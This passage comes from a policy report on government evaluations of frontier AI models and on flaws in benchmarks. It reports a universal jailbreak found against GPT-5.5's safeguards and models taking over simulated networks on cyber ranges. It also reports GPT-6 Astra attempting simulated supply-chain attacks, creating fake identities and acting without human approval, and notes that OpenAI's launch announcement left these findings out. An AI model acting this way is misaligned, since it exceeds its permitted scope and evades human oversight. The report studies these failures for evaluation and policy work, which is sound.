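The official's position lets the Commission act on the summer's incidents, although a company might well challenge that position in court. It is much less useful for preventing future incidents. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the AI Office should learn of these models early. But if the office cannot demand access until a model is on sale or has broken out, its evaluation will come later than the voluntary American ones.

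### What the Code of Practice asks

Most outside testing in Europe is supposed to happen without the Commission ordering it. Developers can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests.

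There are two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The developer can also skip this step if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no suitable evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

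The second exception is understandable because qualified evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the commitment where outside testing is most difficult. A developer with unusual security demands or a tight schedule may find that nobody qualifies. As a partial safeguard under the Code, the developer's report on the model to the AI Office should include the external evaluators' reports or a justification for having none. The report is normally due when the model reaches the market, but a signatory acting in good faith can submit it up to 15 business days late.

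After release, signatories also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model, including versions with few safeguards. The developer still chooses the evaluators in both cases. The Code does not set a common threshold either, because each developer sets its own risk tiers, the levels of capability at which it would consider a risk unacceptable.

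In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, says that the Act requires developers of very capable models to use outside experts for testing. This is stronger than the Act's text, which requires evaluation and adversarial testing and mentions outside testing in its preamble as one way to do it. Signatories have promised outside evaluation, but a company that did not sign could try to show that its internal tests are enough. Most of the relevant providers have signed, so the difference will matter for only a few companies.

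### How the Commission has used its powers

In May 2026 the Commission had no enforceable powers and no access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model it most wanted to examine. This Anthropic model, which has strong hacking abilities, was available only to selected partners. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access, while UK AISI had already tested Mythos. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model unprompted. Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026) confirms that Anthropic had not agreed to anything similar by 11 May.

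A Commission spokesperson responded that once the powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic later offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* notes. The offer was voluntary, and ENISA is not the body that supervises Anthropic.

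The Commission's powers began on 2 August, after the summer's hacking incidents had given it an obvious reason to use them. Officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before the public heard, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, the date given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers before the regulator. A legal note on Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that the requests had already gone out. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also placed the first use of the powers in that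 week. The later date may come from Virkkunen's confirmation of the requests, which Huxiu dates to 29 August.

The requests came in two sets. The first went to developers of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined the informal dialogues. The widely reported figure of "more than 30" is therefore a poor guide to how many developers had to answer questions about dangerous capabilities. Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 101, a provider of a general-purpose model can still be fined for ignoring one.

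On Friday 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic only. Virkkunen told ECO that her officials had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. They asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which cases had affected Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they also asked what the companies had changed in their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The AI Office was still analysing the answers to its August requests.

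No Article 92 evaluation appears to have begun, though one could be under way in private because the article does not require the Commission to announce it. Some reports refer to an "investigation", but the steps they describe are requests for information, and in November Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible next stage. Later that month, Uuk described an open letter in which several civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market.

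The letter also contains the best argument for moving from questions to testing. The most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, including their computing use and test results, and more questions would produce more declarations. The Commission can reply that it has held these powers for only four months and should read the answers before deciding what to test. Both points are reasonable, but with a new model every six months, four months is most of the time between releases.

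### The United Kingdom: testers without a right to test

UK AISI is part of the government's technology department and has no statutory right of access to models. Developers grant access by agreement, and they can decline, set conditions or choose which version to provide. UK AISI also cannot order a developer to fix a problem or delay a release.

In February 2024 Britain's Conservative government accepted that binding rules would eventually be necessary but thought it too early to write them. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to regulate the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. That November its technology secretary said a bill would make the voluntary agreements binding, but no such law has followed.

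The case against a UK law rests mostly on how well the voluntary system has worked. UK AISI was able to test Mythos when the Commission, despite the AI Act, could not. Developers may share more with a technical partner than with a regulator that could fine them, since a company facing penalties will have its lawyers review what its engineers disclose. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so a developer that disliked the law's terms could release its model there late or not at all. A badly drafted law might also set a computing threshold that excludes the next dangerous model.

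But voluntary access can end for reasons unrelated to Britain. Anthropic, for example, did not give Claude Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI after the White House asked for American tests first. A legal duty to provide access would have given the company a reason to refuse that request, though it might still have sided with Washington. A law would also apply equally to all developers, so those who cooperate would not bear burdens that their rivals avoid.

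The comparison with Brussels is weaker evidence against legislation than it first appears, because the Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers in May 2026. Its failure to gain access to Mythos shows what happens without those powers. Its record since August shows that a right of access does not by itself lead to a test. Britain already has the testers, so it would need to add only the right of access.

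A narrow law could therefore solve most of the problem by letting UK AISI demand access when a developer refuses, without creating a licensing system or giving the institute power to fine companies over the results. Developers would have less reason to fear speaking candidly with the institute, and the voluntary agreements could remain the normal route to access. The law could bind only companies that want to do business in Britain, which currently include the leading American ones.

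### China: question banks and pass marks

China comes closest to a government audit against a benchmark. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The company can run the assessment itself or hire somebody to do it. Officials review the results and can put their own questions to the model.

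The tests follow a detailed standard. The first version, TC260-003, came from the national cybersecurity standards committee in February 2024. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and takes over the approach of question banks and pass marks. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so it is formally voluntary, but a company that wants to register has little choice. TC260-003 set these minimum sizes and marks:

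| Test | Size of the question bank | Questions drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

The last row is a sensible addition because, without it, a developer could pass by making the model refuse anything remotely sensitive. Its bank includes harmless questions about China's political system, history and culture, which an overcautious model would probably avoid.

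Training data must also meet pass marks. Human reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and 96 percent of them must be acceptable. Automated tools check at least a tenth of the data, and 98 percent of that sample must be acceptable. The developer may not use a source if more than 5 percent of it is illegal or harmful.

The 2,000 questions must cover 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes inciting subversion of state power, damaging the country's image, promoting terrorism and spreading obscenity. The other four groups are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as leaking trade secrets, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medical advice. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the rest needs 20.

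The standard prescribes the size and coverage of the question banks, but the developer writes the questions and can therefore train its model on them. Held-out tests are meant to prevent this. The regulator's own questions are a better check if developers cannot predict them.

The sampling also leaves some room for luck. Suppose a model properly refuses 93 percent of the questions in a very large bank, which is below the required 95 percent. In a random draw of 300 questions, it needs 285 refusals to pass, and it would reach that number roughly one time in ten. A developer that tests its own model could draw again after a failure and report only the draw that passed. A larger bank is better in most ways, but it would not prevent this.

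A pass shows, at most, that a model usually avoids forbidden content when somebody asks for it in the expected way. It reveals very little about dangerous capability. A model that is extremely good at hacking could pass if it refuses political questions, while a weak model that discusses them freely would fail. The American classified benchmark is designed to give the opposite results for these two models. Even for content, a 90 percent pass mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000, which is too many if one of them could help somebody make a weapon.

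Chinese officials know about the other risks. In an October 2023 draft of TC260-003, the standards committee told developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for these abilities. In September 2025 the committee published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses weapons and loss of human control at more length. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call in general terms for more monitoring and assessment of AI risks but, like the two earlier documents, set no pass mark for dangerous capabilities.

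A company that fails registration cannot lawfully launch its service to the public, a consequence that the Western schemes mostly lack. But the measures exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public. A laboratory could train and use a dangerous model internally without registering it, so the gap that Zhang found in European law exists in China too.

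## What published government evaluations did and found

None of the legal powers described so far has led to a published test of a model's dangerous capabilities. Published government evaluations depend on other kinds of access. Several Chinese developers release their models' weights publicly, and some American developers give government testers access by agreement. CAISI's recent reports mostly cover the downloadable Chinese models, while UK AISI has written mostly about American ones.

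Like medical case reports, which each describe a single patient, these evaluations can establish that something happened, such as a model taking over a simulated network without human help. They are much weaker evidence of how often the same thing would happen elsewhere, or why.

### CAISI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI published five reports on Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026. It rarely needed the developer's permission because the weights were usually public. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the centre downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on its own cloud servers. It used cloud services to access the American comparison models, with their outer safeguards off for the capability tests and on for the safeguards tests. Ordinary customers cannot turn those safeguards off, so even this report on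 a Chinese model relied on American developers' cooperation.

The first report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

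Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates", in a statement that NIST published with the results. CAISI has also published findings favourable to a Chinese model. In the first report, an American model did similar work for 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best model, but in May 2026 CAISI found DeepSeek's new V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

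How far behind the Chinese models appear depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. In December 2025 CAISI reported results on eight benchmarks for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The model scored 89.3 percent on a broad knowledge exam, compared with 89.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5, and slightly beat GPT-5 on one of the mathematics tests. But it scored only 40 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5 for GPT-5.

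DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro roughly level with American models that were then two months old. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks, two of them held-out tests, and found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro came within three points of the newer GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, but scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, CAISI's private software test. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

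CAISI combines the nine scores using item response theory, a method from exam design. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)), then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

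A single ability score can hide how strong a model is in the area that matters most for security. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was similar overall to an American model six months older. In hacking, however, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. A government preparing for cyberattacks should therefore plan around the four-month gap.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and two leading American models also show which benchmarks still had headroom:

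| Benchmark | Subject | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Hacking | 21.4 | 57.2 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 39.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Software | 41.7 | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 91.4 | 92.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 98.6 | 99.5 | 100.0 |

A different American model scored higher on each of the two hacking tests. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 amounts to less than half a problem.

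GLM-5.2 refused most of a private set of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten hacking tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose and had it carry them out as an agent. A test made up only of openly harmful requests would have missed this problem, which supports DualChem's use of questions with an ambiguous purpose. People who download a model's weights can also remove its refusals, so CAISI treats its safeguards results as a lower bound on how easily somebody could misuse the model.

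The last of the five reports, a joint evaluation with UK AISI, came out much faster than the others. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI (2026) published the two institutes' preliminary results on 23 July, four days before that deadline. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench. It reached the most severe kind of result in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it in an average of 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the hacking tasks.

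The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which evaluations the institutes could run, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate is less certain than those for other models. Accepting a narrower test for the sake of speed was probably reasonable, since the warning had to arrive within days.

CAISI seems to have published no later reports on Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that the June instruction to stop publishing would last while officials implemented Executive Order 14409. Two reports still came out in July, so the ban was either partial or loosely enforced at first. By November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

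The 2025 reports measured how far Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's positions. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. The later reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no such measurement, although the administration's AI Action Plan calls for one. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department whether CAISI would test for repetition of party positions in future, and why the department had blocked CAISI's reports.

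### "The Last Ones" and the harder tests that followed

UK AISI's best-known test is "The Last Ones", a cyber range, or simulated network that a model has to attack. It simulates a company network of about 20 computers, with 32 steps between first access and full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI had early access to the model, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

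A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With ten attempts each, chance could explain part of that improvement. But the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that no model had finished it before.

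The range has now given results for models from several developers, all with a limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt:

| Model | Attempts that reached full control | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | not given |
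| GLM-5.2 | not given | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so UK AISI expects that it would have done better with a larger budget. But the test overstates the models' abilities, because the network contains a deliberately planted route to full control, has no defenders, and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access. It declined to say whether the model could break into a well-defended one.

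In the same post, UK AISI predicted that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the best models. By July, four publicly released closed models had finished "The Last Ones", and the best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

The institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has much stronger security and no planted route. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), the institute expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards disabled. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra,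 and notes that an infrastructure fault cut short one further run. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Success rates no longer distinguish the two Astra models on this range, but time and cost do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's successes took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429. Evaluators who record time and cost can therefore still learn from a range that models always solve.

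A mistake in the test network's setup gave the models more initial access than UK AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. Nobody knows how much this helped, or whether GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded every time without it. UK AISI plans to fix the mistake and to test future models from starting points both outside and inside the network. The network also had no human defenders and none of the cloud services that most organisations use.

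Even so, the result had effects that most evaluations do not. According to News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), the researchers found that the result supported classing both models as "Critical", the hacking threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. This is close to an audit verdict because an outside body compared a result with a stated standard, although OpenAI wrote that standard. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to revisit their risk assessments and to treat any from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Its deputy technology chief added that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today.

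### Whether a model stays within its task

The ranges measure what a model can do when testers tell it to attack, not whether it keeps to the limits people set. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks against open-source maintainers in outside evaluations. Such attacks reach victims through software they rely on. Astra also created fake identities, and it sometimes continued after asking for permission and receiving no human approval.

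OpenAI describes these findings in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing. Yet it also presents Astra there as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Both sets of results could be correct. OpenAI's simulation used the company's coding work, which may offer few reasons to attack anything. Astra could also misbehave less often than Sol and still occasionally attempt such an attack. The most useful comparison would be how often each model attempts such attacks in the same test.

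Socket points out that OpenAI left the outside findings out of its launch announcement. Socket sells software security, so it benefits from alarm about such attacks, but anyone can check this claim by comparing the two documents.

### The GPT-5.5 safeguards test

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April 2026, UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability and the safeguards meant to keep the public from using that ability. The institute judged GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks and found it could finish "The Last Ones".

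Unlike Anthropic with Mythos Preview, OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to everybody. The safety of the release depended largely on safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests from ordinary users while allowing them from users OpenAI had vetted.

UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around those safeguards. OpenAI said it then fixed the problem, and that outside testers working for the company confirmed that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But UK AISI could not properly test whether the final version worked. OpenAI released the model anyway, which it was free to do.

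OpenAI may well have fixed the problem, but its evidence concerned jailbreaks that testers had already found and verified, and a change that blocks a known bypass can leave a slightly different one open. To find out, skilled people would have to try again. If UK AISI's team had spent sixty hours on the final version and found nothing, the public would have had good reason to think the safeguards had improved. The company's testers could have done the same work, but their verdict was less independent because OpenAI chose them and reported their results itself.

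Transformer acknowledges that OpenAI had other layers of protection, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts. Most users could not do six hours of expert work, but one expert who finds a bypass can share it with everyone else.

The case is still some of the best public evidence that outside testing is useful, but it lacked a second test of the version customers would get.

### Getting the same result in different laboratories

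A threshold is fair only if two competent laboratories would place the same model on the same side of it. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that members of the international network of institutes already share methods. The Kimi K3 evaluation went further by producing joint results. The two institutes published only one set of figures, so the evaluation was not a replication, and readers cannot tell whether each institute would have reached the same scores alone.

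CAISI's reports show how easily scores can change with the test setup. On the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to format its answer. Without that prompt, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower, a larger difference than any between the leading models on those tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software problems, CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. CAISI thinks the likely reasons are its instructions to the model, its harness and its token limit.

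CAISI first checks its setup by reproducing a developer's published scores on one or two simple benchmarks. This catches a model that is running incorrectly. The check is less useful for agent tests, where the harness matters much more and the developer may have used a different one.

A model's score can change even when the same laboratory reports it. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 on ExploitBench in its report on that model, and 24 in its Kimi K3 report a week later, without explaining the change. The difference is nearly three times the standard error in the first report, so it probably comes from a change in method rather than chance. The difference hardly affects a comparison with Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2. But if a law set a threshold at 23, GLM-5.2 would be below it in the first report and above it in the second.

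### What the published record leaves out

Governments publish only some of their evaluations, and officials decide which. The *Just Security* article, whose author worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department, recounts that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results then went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations, but outsiders have seen reports on only a handful. UK AISI publishes far more, though before Kimi K3 it had never published a separate assessment of a Chinese model.

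This kind of selection makes it hard to judge both the models and the testers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer, reported them privately, or tested for something else.

The evaluations also compare models with one another, but seldom with a control group of people doing the same work. The 20 hours for "The Last Ones" is UK AISI's estimate, not the time a group of experts took. For Zero Energy, the institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is the more urgent question if most attackers for now are people using AI. The number of runs is also small. UK AISI carried out 122 runs in one exercise across seven models and two ranges, an average of fewer than nine for each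 combination.

There is no control group for the developers' decisions either. OpenAI changed its safeguards after UK AISI found the GPT-5.5 bypass, but the company's own testers might have found it a week later. Readers can't estimate how much difference government testers make without knowing what developers had already found and planned to fix before the testers reported, and developers rarely publish that information.

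GPT-5.5 is unusual in having a public record of any change. Outsiders know that OpenAI updated its safeguards, but not how well the new ones resist attack. CAISI's reports on Chinese models do not describe any changes the developers made in response. Fixes to open models would have limited effect in any case, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

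## Studies of how well benchmarks measure capability and risk

A score that carries a legal consequence should be valid, reproducible, uncontaminated and precise. It is valid if the test measures the ability the rule is about, and reproducible if another competent laboratory would get the same result. It is contaminated if the model saw the questions or answers in training. It is precise enough if chance alone could not easily have moved it across the threshold. Many well-known benchmarks fall short on at least one of these points. Most of the evidence concerns benchmarks from academics and companies, so it may not fully apply to governments' own tests.

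### Whether a test measures the right thing

Testers can't observe "hacking ability" or "reasoning" directly, so they choose tasks to stand in for them. Construct validity is the degree to which scores on those tasks support claims about the ability being tested. If a model could pass a hacking test by remembering published attacks, the test would be a poor guide to whether the model can find new ones.

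Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, narrowed them down by keyword and with a language model's help, and had 29 experts assess those that remained. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Most defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only about half gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

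One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score on a benchmark that reuses its questions does not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

The review covers peer-reviewed conference papers, so it leaves out many benchmarks that companies and specialist bodies release themselves. Its percentages are approximate because the experts had to use judgment, and two experts assessing the same paper agreed only moderately.

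In a newer study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the validity of benchmarks by running 53 models on 56 of them and comparing the rankings. If two benchmarks both measure refusal of harmful requests, models that do well on one should do well on the other. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, rankings on reasoning tests should match each other more closely than they match rankings on knowledge tests.

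In the first comparison, model rankings on safety benchmarks with the same label, such as refusal or bias, often agreed only weakly, and some were negatively correlated. Rankings on capability benchmarks agreed much better, but those on reasoning tests matched those on knowledge tests about as well as they matched those on other reasoning tests. A benchmark's scoring method was a better predictor than its subject of which other benchmarks would produce similar rankings. For example, tests that use a language model to grade written answers tended to rank models similarly.

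BBQ, a test of social bias, may partly measure reasoning ability. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

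If a law required developers to pass "a recognised refusal benchmark", they could choose among tests that rank the same models quite differently. Safety may have several parts that vary independently, so the tests could disagree without any of them being bad, and legislators would have to say which part they meant. The study did find a clear tendency for models that refused more harmful requests to refuse more harmless ones too, which supports China's decision to set pass marks for both. All the benchmarks in the study use single exchanges, so it provides little evidence about cyber ranges and other long tasks.

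### Faulty tests and leaked answers

A benchmark that covers the right subject can still mark correct answers wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects, was for a while the standard test of AI programming. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, then writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works.

OpenAI created the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138.

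The most common flaw was that hidden tests required details missing from the description. One such test requires a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check for work beyond what is described, and in one case the description covers one fault while the tests check the repair of three.

OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found that at least 59.4 percent of those, or 82 problems, were flawed. The Decoder applied that percentage to the whole benchmark, but the 82 problems are 16.4 percent of the full set. OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so unfair tests are probably rarer among the other 362. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent, so small differences near that level were no longer good evidence of programming skill.

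The answers had also leaked. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's ID to recite details of the fix. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the description did not.

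Unfair tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, but the two errors do not cancel out. A model that has memorized the published fix can pass an unfair test that a model better at programming fails because it has never seen the fix, so the benchmark rewards exposure to the answers. The Decoder noted that OpenAI might have a competitive reason to retire a test that makes rivals look good. But OpenAI published examples from its own model as well as its rivals', and anyone can check them against the public problems.

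OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken. Human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

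By then the best pass rate had reached 80.3 percent. If 30 percent of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70 percent, so models must have been passing many broken tasks. One reason is that weak tests accept incomplete fixes, and another is copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

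Reproducing a score does not reveal this kind of problem. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, describes checking its setup by reproducing OpenAI's reported result for GPT-5.4. The match is good evidence that both groups ran the benchmark in much the same way, but two laboratories can also get the same score from a test with wrong answers in its key.

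Private benchmark questions can also contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research group Epoch AI. An early second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says this version corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42 percent of the set.

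The early estimate was therefore too low by a factor of about eight, even though specialists had checked the problems. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an aggregator's summary of Epoch's announcements, says that scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. If so, the errors would have mattered little to a government that only wanted to know which model was best, but correcting them could have moved an unchanged model past a government's fixed threshold.

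A small internal check may therefore miss most of the errors in the NSA's classified benchmark. But AI tools, which both OpenAI and Epoch used, have made such checks cheaper, so a government could reasonably re-examine its benchmarks every few months. People would still need to confirm the results, since the engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro found problems that the AI agents missed.

### The same model under different test conditions

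ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and then win in few moves. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize runs the test, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a best score of 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with the other.

The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. It lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep during a game. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before acting:

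| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness, 62.7 percent. The 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7 percent run, so the lower score did not come from a smaller budget.

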